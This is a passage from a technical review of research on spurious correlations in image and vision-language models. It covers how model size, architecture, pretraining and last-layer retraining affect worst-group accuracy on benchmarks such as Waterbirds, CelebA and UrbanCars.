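
Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) control for several of these differences in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, which is mainly about whether an attacker can tell which images a network trained on. They fine-tuned eight architectures on Waterbirds, all with 20 to 30 million parameters and ImageNet-1k pretraining. For each one, they searched the same grid of four learning rates and three weight penalties, then averaged the results over 16 runs.

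| Convolutional network | WGA | Transformer | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | Hiera-T | 43.6% |
| BiT-S | 42.4% | ViT-S | 43.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.7% | DeiT-III-S | 51.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | 51.9% | Swin-T | 52.1% |

The best convolutional network and the best transformer both reached about 52%, but scores varied by 17.5 points among the convolutional networks and by 8.5 among the transformers. ViT-S and DeiT-III-S share an architecture, so the gap of nearly 8 points between them comes from the pretraining recipe. On CelebA, the four networks tested all scored between 42.7% and 44.8%, and ConvNeXtV2-T and Swin-T were again almost level.

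These figures are low for Waterbirds because the privacy tests required Zhang and colleagues to train each network on half of the data, which left only 28 images of waterbirds on land. They also stopped training before the networks fitted every image. The ranking might change with the full dataset or longer training. Even so, their comparison controls for size, pretraining dataset and tuning effort better than the earlier studies.

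Zhang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy 4.7 points higher for "DeiT-S" than Ghosal and Li do, and say that this raises concerns about the earlier evaluation. This criticism is the weaker of the two, because they appear to compare their 51.5% for DeiT-III-S with the 46.7% that the 2022 version of Ghosal and Li's paper reports for the original DeiT-S. The journal version reports 65.1% for DeiT-III-Small. Zhang and colleagues' other objection, that a gap between DeiT and BiT cannot be attributed to architecture, is sounder because DeiT's pretraining recipe includes many augmentation and regularization techniques that BiT's does not.

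*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) also finds that transformers are as biased towards spurious features as convolutional networks are, and concludes that self-attention alone does not make a network ignore them. It tested how much each family relies on simple patterns, backgrounds and textures, and included ConvNeXt among the convolutional networks. In the background test, ConvNeXt-B lost 3.5 points of accuracy when the object appeared on a background from a random class instead of its own class.

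*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) compared Swin and ConvNeXt on simulated scenes in which one factor changes at a time, using four sizes of each network and both ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-22k pretraining. ConvNeXt handled changes in the object's scale and pose and the shift to simulated images better, while Swin did better when something partly hid the object. In both families, robustness to every factor improved with network size and with more pretraining data. The results suggest that which family is more robust depends on the kind of change, but they bear only indirectly on Waterbirds because the networks were not trained on data with a deliberate spurious correlation.

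Vision transformers and convolutional networks may differ little when trained with methods designed to reduce reliance on the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a method that trains a classifier on images with swapped backgrounds. On Waterbirds, replacing the ResNet-50 classifier with a ViT slightly raised average accuracy but slightly lowered worst-group accuracy. The optimizer was adapted to the ViT with a standard recipe but not retuned, so the ViT might have done better with more tuning.

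The main result still favouring transformers is their lead of 6 to 11 points over ConvNeXt after ImageNet-21k pretraining. The matched comparison by Zhang and colleagues does not test this lead, because all their networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Testing it would require tuning Swin and ConvNeXt separately, at the same size and resolution, after the same ImageNet-21k pretraining.

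## The case that scale alone is not a reliable remedy

The larger DINOv2 networks did better on most tasks, but each had a last layer fitted to the task first. Many users skip that step and apply a vision-language model as it is. Such a model has an image network and a text network, trained together to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. In zero-shot classification, which requires no fine-tuning, the model compares an image's embedding with those of prompts such as "a photo of a sedan car" and picks the class whose prompt is most similar.

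Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested whether larger vision-language models depend less on spurious cues. They evaluated 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Larger models were usually more accurate on ImageNet, but size poorly predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

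### Correlations across 194 models

The table gives Spearman rank correlations between model size and score. A value of 1 means that ordering the models by size also orders them by score, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

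Sarridis and colleagues attribute the decline in the first row to the number of spurious attributes, which is one in CelebA and two in UrbanCars. Two benchmarks are too few to establish this, especially since they differ in many other ways. CelebA consists of real portraits, while UrbanCars consists of images of cars pasted onto background scenes.

The correlation with data size is also partly due to the inclusion of models that barely work. The models trained on the smallest dataset, with 13 million pairs, averaged only 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% WGA on UrbanCars.

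### Comparisons in which only size varies

Larger models often have better training data and higher-resolution input images, so correlations with model size can't isolate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore selected 11 series of vision transformers, with the models in each series sharing a model family, training dataset, image resolution and patch size. They compared each model with every larger one in its series, making 26 comparisons in total.

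| Measure | Average change with the larger model | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.6 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA WGA | −0.6 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars WGA | −4.2 points | 12 | 13 |

One UrbanCars comparison was a tie. The 0.6-point change on CelebA is negligible, because it amounts to one image if the worst group is the 180 blond men in the standard test set.

The longest series consists of CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, about two billion image-text pairs from the web. On UrbanCars, WGA was 72.8% for the Large model (L), 48.8% for Huge (H), 70.0% for the still larger g and 78.4% for bigG, the largest. The apparent effect of size depends on which two models are compared, and ranges from a loss of 24 points between L and H to a gain of almost 30 points between H and bigG. The average across all six pairs is a gain of 6.3 points for the larger model.

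The Huge size does not inherently fail. It also did worst of three sizes trained on CommonCrawl data (48.0%, 26.8% and 55.6%), but it did best in a CLIPA series trained on DataComp (52.8%, 79.2% and 58.4%).

Small test groups explain some of this variation, but not the largest jumps. The UrbanCars test set has 1,000 images, according to *Inference Dynamics*, divided equally among eight groups, so each group has 125. A score near 60% then has a standard error of about 4.4 points. The LAION-2B gain from L to bigG amounts to seven images and could be chance. The drop from L to H amounts to 30 images, which is too many to put down to the choice of test images. (The 70.0% for g probably averages two models, because no single model can score exactly 70.0% on 125 images. Training details may therefore vary within the series as well as size.)

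The average loss of 4.2 points is weak evidence that increasing model size does harm, because the 26 comparisons are not independent. A series of three models contributes three comparisons, and the change in the third is the sum of the changes in the other two. Some series are also nearly identical. For example, the three SigLIP 2 series differ only in image resolution, and their Large models all scored 85.5% or 85.6% on CelebA.

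The loss also comes mainly from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, both trained on Google's WebLI dataset. Their nine comparisons average a loss of 14.9 points, while the other 17 average a gain of 1.5. WGA fell from Base to Large in all five of their series, by 10 to 48 points, then rose by 16 and 35 points in the two series that include a still larger model. Something evidently went wrong with these Large models on UrbanCars, but if WGA fell steadily with size, it would not have risen at the next step. The comparisons support the claim that a larger model may be much better or much worse, not that larger models are generally worse.

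### Sensitivity to the prompts

The wording of the prompts also affects the UrbanCars result. Sarridis and colleagues described urban cars as "compact", "sports" or "sedan" cars and country cars as "truck", "jeep" or "pickup" cars. They avoided the words "urban" and "country" because these could also match the background. But *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), which introduced UrbanCars, lists vans among the country cars, and no prompt mentions vans. A model that matches vans most closely to "compact car" will do badly on country cars for a reason unrelated to the scene.

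As a check, Sarridis and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 80 prompt templates normally used for ImageNet. The correlation between model size and WGA was almost unchanged on CelebA, at 0.49, but rose from 0.05 to 0.19 on UrbanCars. With 194 models, 0.19 is statistically significant. The general pattern therefore held, but UrbanCars now showed a weak relationship where there had been none. They did not report the matched comparisons with the new prompts, so it is unclear whether the sharp drops in individual series would remain.

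### Which cue matters

To find out where increasing model size stops helping, Sarridis and colleagues divided the UrbanCars images by which cues conflict with the type of car: the background, the second object (such as a cow beside a city car), or both.

| Conflicting cues | Correlation of accuracy with model size | Correlation of accuracy with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
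| Object only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

They concluded that larger models use context better, which helps when the context agrees with the label and becomes unreliable when it doesn't. The figures only partly support this. If larger models relied more on context, accuracy should fall with size where both cues mislead, but the correlation there is slightly positive.

A conflicting background hardly changes the correlation with model size, while a conflicting object halves it. The larger models therefore struggle mostly with the object beside the car, and the number of misleading cues does not fully explain their difficulty.

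### Patch size, training data and model family

A ViT with larger patches processes an image more coarsely. At a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, 16-pixel patches divide an image into 196 pieces and 32-pixel patches divide it into 49. In seven matched comparisons, moving from 16 to 32 pixels lowered UrbanCars WGA by an average of 6.8 points and raised CelebA WGA by an average of 1.6. UrbanCars WGA fell in six of the seven pairs, though three of those falls were under two points. It rose by 9.2 points in the seventh pair, which was trained on DataComp. ImageNet accuracy also rose only in that pair, so its two models may differ in more than patch size.

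Coarse patches plausibly do more harm in scenes with several objects than in close-ups of faces. This matters when comparing model sizes, because larger public models often also have smaller patches.

Sarridis and colleagues consider training data a better predictor of robustness than size. In their main example, models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B dataset averaged 78.7% WGA on UrbanCars, while models trained on the similarly large CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. They attribute the gap to curation alone, but the two sets of models also differ in architecture and training method. Other pairs of datasets show no such gap. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and models trained on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0%. Those trained on the curated DFN-2B averaged 62.8%, compared with 62.2% for the loosely filtered LAION-2B.

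The ranking of model families depends on the benchmark as well. The table shows the averages for selected families.

| Family | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileCLIP2 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| SigLIP | 79.7% | 87.0% | 67.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 74.1% | 83.7% | 61.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | 82.1% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| CLIP with a ViT | 62.0% | 71.0% | 53.3% |
| CLIP with a ResNet | 54.1% | 55.1% | 50.8% |

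ConvNeXt ranked fifth of 13 families on UrbanCars, and ResNet ranked last. This is weak evidence that ConvNeXt resists spurious cues better than ResNet or ViT, because the families were trained on different data. Most public ResNet versions of CLIP date from the early years of CLIP, when datasets were smaller. The ViT average also includes the models with 3.8% ImageNet accuracy.

Results for individual models show more clearly that a small network can do well. Only six of the 194 models ranked in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars. Among those six, a Base-sized SigLIP 2 model scored 83.2% on UrbanCars, while the much larger LAION-2B bigG model scored 78.4%.

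### Benchmarks on which larger models do better

Two other studies of zero-shot models found a more consistent benefit from size. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected photographs of 45 kinds of animals on usual and unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. They called the dataset CounterAnimal and measured how far accuracy drops on the unusual backgrounds. They tested what appear to be the same four sizes of LAION-2B model:

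| Size | UrbanCars WGA | CounterAnimal accuracy, unusual backgrounds | CounterAnimal drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 72.8% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |
| H | 48.8% | 73.1% | 12.6 points |
| g | 70.0% | 73.3% | 13.5 points |
| bigG | 78.4% | 77.0% | 10.6 points |

The H model was clearly better than L here, so its failure on UrbanCars was probably due to the pasted objects or the prompts in that benchmark, not a general dependence on backgrounds.

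However, CounterAnimal may make larger models look more robust than they are. Wang and colleagues kept only the animals and backgrounds that lowered the accuracy of one small model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and larger models may not make the same mistakes. They left out the ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M models when they analysed size, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. They also found that more data alone did little, since training a ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M reduced its accuracy drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points.

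Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for images that CLIP confidently assigns to the wrong ImageNet class. Some of these errors came from spurious visual cues and others from ambiguous words, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. They measured how well the prompt for each class separates true examples from these misleading images. Larger models, from ViT-B/32 up to ViT-H/14, consistently separated them better. But patch size also fell from 32 pixels to 14 over this range, so smaller patches may explain part of the improvement.

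A network can become more accurate without relying less on the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to count the errors that the background causes. They used an image-editing model to make 33,000 images of objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds. For each wrong prediction, they hid groups of similar patches from the network in turn to find the regions that supported the prediction. If these regions lay mainly outside the object, they counted the error as background-driven.

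For the LAION-2B models, accuracy rose slightly with size, from 59.7% for L to 60.2% for H and 61.6% for bigG. The background-driven share of errors was 16.9%, 16.4% and 17.8%, respectively. Multiplying these shares by the models' error rates gives background-driven errors on 6.5% to 6.8% of all images at every size, so the small gain in accuracy came from fewer errors of other kinds. When Agarwal and colleagues made the objects smaller, the share rose to about a third for all three models, with bigG doing slightly better than the other two.

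Hiding patches of an image to find what caused a prediction also casts doubt on what CounterAnimal measures. For a ViT-B/16, the background accounted for 6.2% of the errors on the usual backgrounds and 7.3% on the unusual ones, and most errors were confusions between similar animals. Larger models may therefore do better on CounterAnimal largely because they are better at telling similar species apart. This explanation depends on how well hiding patches reveals the cause of a prediction, which is hard to verify.

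Networks can also continue to rely on a cue that is common in the pretraining data when both model and data size increase. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and that adding one to other images makes networks more likely to predict "carton". They found similar watermarked cartons in LAION. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on the carton class by 12 points for a zero-shot ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M and by 16 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B. With 50 carton images, the difference between the models is only two images, but both still used the watermark.

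### What zero-shot accuracy shows about features

A zero-shot classifier works like a last layer whose weights come from the text network. Its WGA is therefore more comparable to base WGA than to DFR WGA. A low score does not necessarily mean that the embedding describes the car poorly, since the prompt for "truck" may partly match countryside and cows.

The SigLIP 2 results suggest that the prompts sometimes cause low scores. SigLIP 2's Large model scored far below its Base model on UrbanCars, but in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Large did better than Base on a version of Waterbirds after the correction for the background. This evidence is weak because the datasets differ. Refitting the last layer on balanced UrbanCars images would test the explanation directly.

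An example from Dreyer and colleagues shows how much a model's sensitivity to a spurious feature can depend on its last layer. They fitted a linear classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, to the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. Adding a red tint to the images lowered its accuracy on melanomas by about 21 points. They then kept the image network the same and refitted the classifier after randomly varying the part of the embedding that represents redness, which reduced the drop to about 5 points.

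Zero-shot tests also can't show how size affects learning from biased task data, because the models never train on the task. Any reliance on the background or the object must come from pretraining. With ordinary training, the ResNet-50 in *Peel, Don't Whack* has a WGA of 20.0%, well below the average of every zero-shot family in the table above. Larger models might respond differently to fine-tuning, where the effect of size can also depend on how the experimenter balances the classes.

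### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models connect an image network to a language model and answer questions about pictures. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested several such models on questions where a misleading cue suggests the wrong answer. For example, a person holding an umbrella in sunshine may lead a model to answer that it is raining.

They built the benchmark from questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had answered wrongly:

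1. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that seemed to come from a spurious cue.
2. For each question, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer stayed the same.
3. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

This left 124 original questions and 1,240 generated pictures with the cue. Two model families allow a comparison of known sizes:

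| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |

Random guessing would score 40.7%. The larger Llama did better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but worse on both kinds of misleading ones. The larger Qwen did better on the original questions and about the same on the generated pictures. The differences on the original questions were eight questions for Llama and five for Qwen.

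Even the Llama result on the generated pictures is doubtful. In a separate test of prompts, Yang and colleagues report 29.8% for the smaller Llama with a direct prompt, not 42.6%. The difference between these two figures is almost three times the gap between the smaller and larger models, and the larger model would be ahead if the lower figure were used.

Size may matter little here because most of the extra parameters are in the language model, while some of the bias arises before the language model processes the image. *SpurLens* (2025) found spurious biases in the image embeddings alone.

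Changes to the prompt and the training data had larger effects than choosing the Qwen model with more than four times as many parameters, which gained only 4 points. When Yang and colleagues told the smaller Qwen to describe possible misleading features before answering, and not to rely on them, its accuracy on the generated pictures rose from 41.8% to 56.9%. Fine-tuning it on generated pictures for some of the cues raised its accuracy on original questions with unseen cues from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about 14 points.

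## Whether the studies measure what a network has learned or what it uses

Studies may disagree about the effect of size partly because they use different scores. Base WGA depends on both a network's embedding and how its last layer uses that embedding, while DFR WGA depends mostly on the embedding. Increasing network size could therefore lower base WGA in one study and raise DFR WGA in another without the results contradicting each other.

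The table sorts the main experiments on size and architecture by what their scores reflect.

| Experiment | Score | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Random features on Waterbirds, with fixed image features | Base WGA | Use |
| Widened ResNets on CelebA | Base WGA | Representation and use |
| Fine-tuned pretrained networks, from ResNet to ConvNeXt | DFR WGA | Mostly representation |
| Four sizes of DINOv2, last layer fitted on balanced data | DFR WGA | Mostly representation |
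| Four sizes of DINOv2, last layer fitted on skewed data | WGA | Representation and use |
| Vision transformers against convolutional networks | Base WGA | Representation and use |
| Zero-shot vision-language models | Zero-shot WGA | Representation and the fit of the prompts |

All the evidence that size does harm comes from scores that depend partly on how a network uses its features. Only the random-features experiment isolates a single cause, and that cause is use. The best evidence that size helps comes from DFR WGA, which is meant to measure what a network has learned. However, size also helped on some scores that depend on use. Larger DINOv2 networks did better with a last layer fitted on skewed data, and both larger language models had a higher base WGA on MultiNLI. The choice of score therefore can't explain the whole disagreement.

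Base scores also depend on how the network is trained. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with appropriate class balancing.

### Where the two scores disagree

In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, the network with the highest base worst-group accuracy (WGA), a ResNet-101 at 51%, was not among the most accurate. Its in-distribution accuracy was 95.45%, compared with 96.2% for ConvNeXt-XLarge. After last-layer retraining, the most accurate networks also had the highest WGA. Izmailov and colleagues infer that some networks have a higher base WGA because their last layer weights the features better, not because they learned better features. The ResNet-101's lead may also be partly luck, because many of the better networks had a base WGA between 40% and 50%, and one percentage point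 is only about two test images.

The effect of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is clearer because the architecture stays the same. The ResNet-50 trained on CelebA without weight decay had the highest DFR WGA, but its base WGA was about 5 points below the best. On Waterbirds, removing weight decay also lowered base WGA but left DFR WGA close to its best value. FMOW was the only dataset where some weight decay seemed to improve the features. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that, on Waterbirds and CelebA, strong weight decay mainly makes the last layer rely less on the spurious feature.

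A strong penalty also helped the large reweighted networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained, and it may have worked in the same way. The weight-decay experiment doesn't establish this, because it used ERM and only one network size.

When Izmailov and colleagues trained networks with reweighting or Group DRO, worst-group accuracy on several datasets fell as training continued, and stopping early prevented the fall. After DFR, however, networks trained to the end scored about as well as those stopped early. The longer training had evidently changed the last layer's weighting without destroying the core features.

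Group DRO's advantage over ERM also came mostly from the last layer. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 trained with early-stopped Group DRO had a base WGA of 90.6%, compared with about 69% for ERM, but the gap disappeared after DFR. DFR did not improve the best Group DRO runs, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal.

These networks began with pretrained features, which may be harder to lose than features that a network has to learn from the skewed data.

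### Networks trained from scratch

Kirichenko and colleagues also measured both scores for networks trained from random initial weights. The table includes their results on ColorMNIST, where a small convolutional network sorts handwritten digits into five classes, each with a matching colour. The percentages after ColorMNIST are the share of training images that have their class's matching colour.

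| Network and data | Base WGA | DFR WGA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CelebA, pretrained | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA, from scratch | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds, pretrained | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds, from scratch | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| Small network, ColorMNIST, 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| Small network, ColorMNIST, 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| Small network, ColorMNIST, 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
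| Small network, ColorMNIST, 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The CelebA network trained from scratch is the most relevant to width. It learned its features from skewed data alone and got most of its worst group wrong, but a new last layer raised its worst-group accuracy by 45 points. A network can therefore have a worst-group error of 60%, like the widest CelebA networks in the 2020 study, and still have learned good core features.

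On Waterbirds, by contrast, the network trained from scratch stayed, even after DFR, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its low base WGA reflects poor features, probably because 4,795 images are too few for it to learn to recognize birds.

The ColorMNIST results show that a stronger correlation can harm both the features a network learns and its use of them, but to very different degrees. Raising the share of matching colours from 80% to 95% lowered base WGA by 44 points but DFR WGA by only 2. At 99.5%, base WGA was zero and DFR WGA had fallen another 11 points.

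A linear classifier can sometimes predict an easy feature from an embedding trained for another purpose, so a high DFR WGA does not prove that the network learned the core feature in training. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this with Dominoes images, in which the top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1 (the spurious feature) and the bottom half shows a harder core feature. They trained a ResNet-20 on the top halves alone, then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom halves. Accuracy was 92.5% for telling 7s from 9s and 92.1% for telling coats from dresses, but only 61.4% for telling cars from trucks.

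Networks trained on whole images did better than this on all three versions when the top half matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, so they had learned something about the core feature. When the match was perfect, only the network trained on pairs of digits was clearly better, at 99% compared with about 92%. A fair test of whether a network has learned an easy core feature therefore needs a comparison network whose training never rewarded learning it.

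### Correcting a network after training

Even when a network fails on its worst group, its own last layer can weight the core feature well enough to classify images by it. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images. Without refitting the last layer, they measured a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on the same birds against a plain grey background, so the network could classify the birds, but the background often outweighed them.

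They also found that the network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a positive score means "waterbird", a waterbird adds 2, a landbird subtracts 2, and a land background subtracts 3. A waterbird on land then scores −1 and a landbird on land scores −5, so the network classifies both as landbirds. Moving the cut-off for land backgrounds from 0 to −3 would separate them correctly.

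Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, tested this kind of correction, along with last-layer retraining, in direct response to the finding that larger models do worse on small groups. They started from networks trained by ERM and applied one of two corrections:

- **Classifier retraining.** Retrain only the last layer, as in DFR, for example on data from which they had discarded part of the larger groups.
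- **Threshold correction.** Keep the last layer but use a different cut-off for each value of the spurious attribute, chosen on a validation set.

Threshold correction requires knowing the spurious attribute of every new image, while classifier retraining needs it only for the images used in retraining. But threshold correction helps show what the original network had learned, because moving the cut-off cannot change the order of scores among images with the same background. If a new cut-off restores accuracy on waterbirds on land, the network must already have scored most of them above most landbirds on land.

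In a visualization of the embeddings, images from the same group clustered reasonably well, and the groups' scores were shifted relative to one another in a consistent way. Both corrections were competitive with methods that change the training itself. Menon and colleagues concluded that, in certain settings, the bias of an overparameterized network can be confined to its last layer. They also found that, with correction, increasing model complexity can improve worst-group error. These results are the most direct evidence that extra size can harm the use of core features without harming the features themselves, although they don't show that this always happens.

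Kirichenko and colleagues criticized Menon and colleagues for retraining on part of the training set instead of held-out data. In their own comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was less than 3 points lower with reused training data than with held-out data. The gap was largest on CivilComments, where reusing training data raised worst-group accuracy only from 55.6% to 58.0%, while held-out data raised it to 70.1%.

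In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) projected a ResNet-50's embeddings of Waterbirds images onto two dimensions. The minority groups looked better separated from the majority groups among images the network had not trained on than among its training images. Their method therefore trains the feature extractor on one part of the training set and the last layer on another.

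If larger networks fit more of their training images, reusing those images should understate feature quality most for the largest networks. The improvement with size that Menon and colleagues found is therefore unlikely to result from this reuse.

### Separate neurons for core and spurious features

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied why retraining the last layer works. In one of their tasks, each input is a list of 1s and −1s. The core feature is the product of ten of these values and always matches the label. The spurious feature is the product of four others and matches the label in 90% of examples. They trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons, giving it new examples at every step so that it could not benefit from memorizing.

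The neurons split into two sets, one that learned the spurious feature early and kept it, and one that began to learn the core feature later. The table shows the average size of the last-layer weights on each set before and after Qiu and colleagues retrained that layer.

| Last layer | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Retrained on skewed data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.6 |
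| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |

Retraining on balanced data almost removed the spurious neurons from the decision, although the neurons themselves still encoded the spurious feature.

A simplified model explains why the original last layer keeps them. Let γ_c be the amount that the core neurons add to the score for the correct label. Let γ_s be the amount that the spurious neurons add for majority examples and subtract for minority examples. If the spurious feature matches the label in a share λ of the examples, the average loss is

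L = −λ ln φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) ln φ(γ_c − γ_s), where φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If λ = 0.9 and the network has learned the core feature moderately well (γ_c = 1), the loss is lowest when γ_s is about 1.6. A minority example then has a margin of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the network gets it wrong. On balanced data, λ is 0.5 and the loss is lowest at γ_s = 0, which gives every example a margin of 1. The core neurons are equally good in both cases. With λ = 0.9, the network classifies minority examples correctly only once γ_c exceeds about 1.4.

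The spurious feature also slows learning of the core feature. Once the network has fully learned the spurious feature but not yet the core one, the gradient for the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal size, which is 36% when λ is 0.9 and 19% when it is 0.95. With unlimited new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature even at λ = 0.99, but with limited data the slower learning led to worse final performance. Low base WGA in a network trained on limited data can therefore result from both causes.

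The evidence for separate neurons is weaker in image networks. Qiu and colleagues fitted one new last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the spurious feature, then counted the neurons with substantial weights in each. On Waterbirds, they found 135 core neurons and 72 spurious neurons, with 6 in common. On CelebA, they found 149 and 134, with 12 in common. They take the small overlap as a sign of separation, but it is roughly what chance would produce. Before retraining, 1,622 neurons were active on Waterbirds and 1,449 on CelebA. Core and spurious sets of the same sizes, chosen at random from these neurons, would share about 6 neurons on Waterbirds and 14 on CelebA.

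*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) found instead that, in several pretrained embeddings of Waterbirds images, the spurious features were entangled with the rest and hard to remove, even with full knowledge of what they were. Last-layer retraining can still work in such a network because it needs only a weighted sum that separates the labels in every group, not a separate set of neurons for each feature.

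The analysis by Qiu and colleagues also suggests one way extra width could help. In their simplified network, neurons that have specialized in the spurious feature no longer receive gradient towards the core feature, so a small network may have too few neurons left to learn the core feature. Extra width could then help a network learn the core feature even while it makes the last layer use that feature less well.

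### A test that would separate the two kinds of harm

The published base scores for the widened CelebA networks are consistent with two explanations. The last layers may have given too little weight to good features, or the widest networks may have memorized the few blond men instead of learning what blond hair looks like on a man.

Measuring DFR WGA at each width would distinguish these explanations. An experimenter would train the same ResNets from random initial weights at widths from 1 to 96, once with reweighting and once with ERM, then refit each last layer on the same group-balanced, held-out images. If DFR WGA stayed level or rose with width while base WGA fell, greater width would mainly harm how networks use core features. If both fell, wider networks would probably have learned worse core features. The experiments by Menon and colleagues come close to this test and suggest that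 the harm is to use, but a full series of widths would show whether that result holds across the range.

The comparison would also have to account for the longer embeddings of wider ResNets. Projecting every embedding to the same length would show how much length affects the score. Applying the same procedure to untrained networks of each width would show how much of the score depends on training.

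DFR WGA could also fall because a network learned the core feature and then discarded it. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* points out that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer, and it retrains the classifier on features from all layers instead. A wide network might therefore represent blond hair well in its middle layers but lose that information before the embedding. Fitting classifiers to the earlier layers as well would show whether the network had discarded the core feature or never learned it.

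## Why width at fixed data and pretrained scale give different results

The studies disagree about size partly because they used different scores and partly because they enlarged their models in different ways. Sagawa and colleagues added width or random features and changed nothing else. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, compared networks of different sizes with and without pretraining. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* applied class balancing to pretrained networks of several sizes.

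The table lists the main experiments that measured WGA with each network's own last layer.

| Study | What grew | What stayed fixed | Starting weights | Training objective | Zero training error? | WGA as size grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | Width of a ResNet-10 | Training images | Random | Group reweighting | At large widths | Fell |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Number of random features | Training images, image features | Frozen pretrained ResNet-18 | Group reweighting | At large sizes | Fell past the threshold |
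| The same two models | As above | As above | As above | ERM | At large sizes | Low throughout |
| The same two models | As above | As above | As above | ERM on a group-balanced subset | At large sizes | Rose |
| Pham and colleagues | Depth or width | Training images | Random | ERM | Yes, or nearly | Flat |
| Pham and colleagues | Depth or width | Training images, pretraining data | Pretrained | ERM | Yes, or nearly | Rose on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, flat on CelebA |
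| Ghosal and colleagues | Size of a ViT or BiT | Training images, pretraining data | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | ERM | Yes, except the smallest ViT | Rose |
| *The Group Robustness is in the Details* | Size of a ConvNeXt-V2, Swin or BERT | Training images, pretraining data | Pretrained | ERM, unbalanced classes | At larger sizes | Flat or fell |
| *The Group Robustness is in the Details* | As above | As above | Pretrained | ERM, suitable class balancing | At larger sizes, but never on MultiNLI | Mostly rose |

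Many of the networks that improved with size also fitted all their training data, so a perfect fit is not enough to cause harm. The training objective and the starting weights differ more consistently between the networks that improved with size and those that got worse.

### The same change with and without pretraining

Pham and colleagues studied the case where group labels are unknown, so they trained every network by ERM. They used ResNets, VGGs, BERTs and MobileNets (small convolutional networks for devices such as phones). Some series varied depth, such as ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, and others varied width, such as ResNet-18s with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the usual channels. They trained the ResNets and BERTs from both pretrained and random weights.

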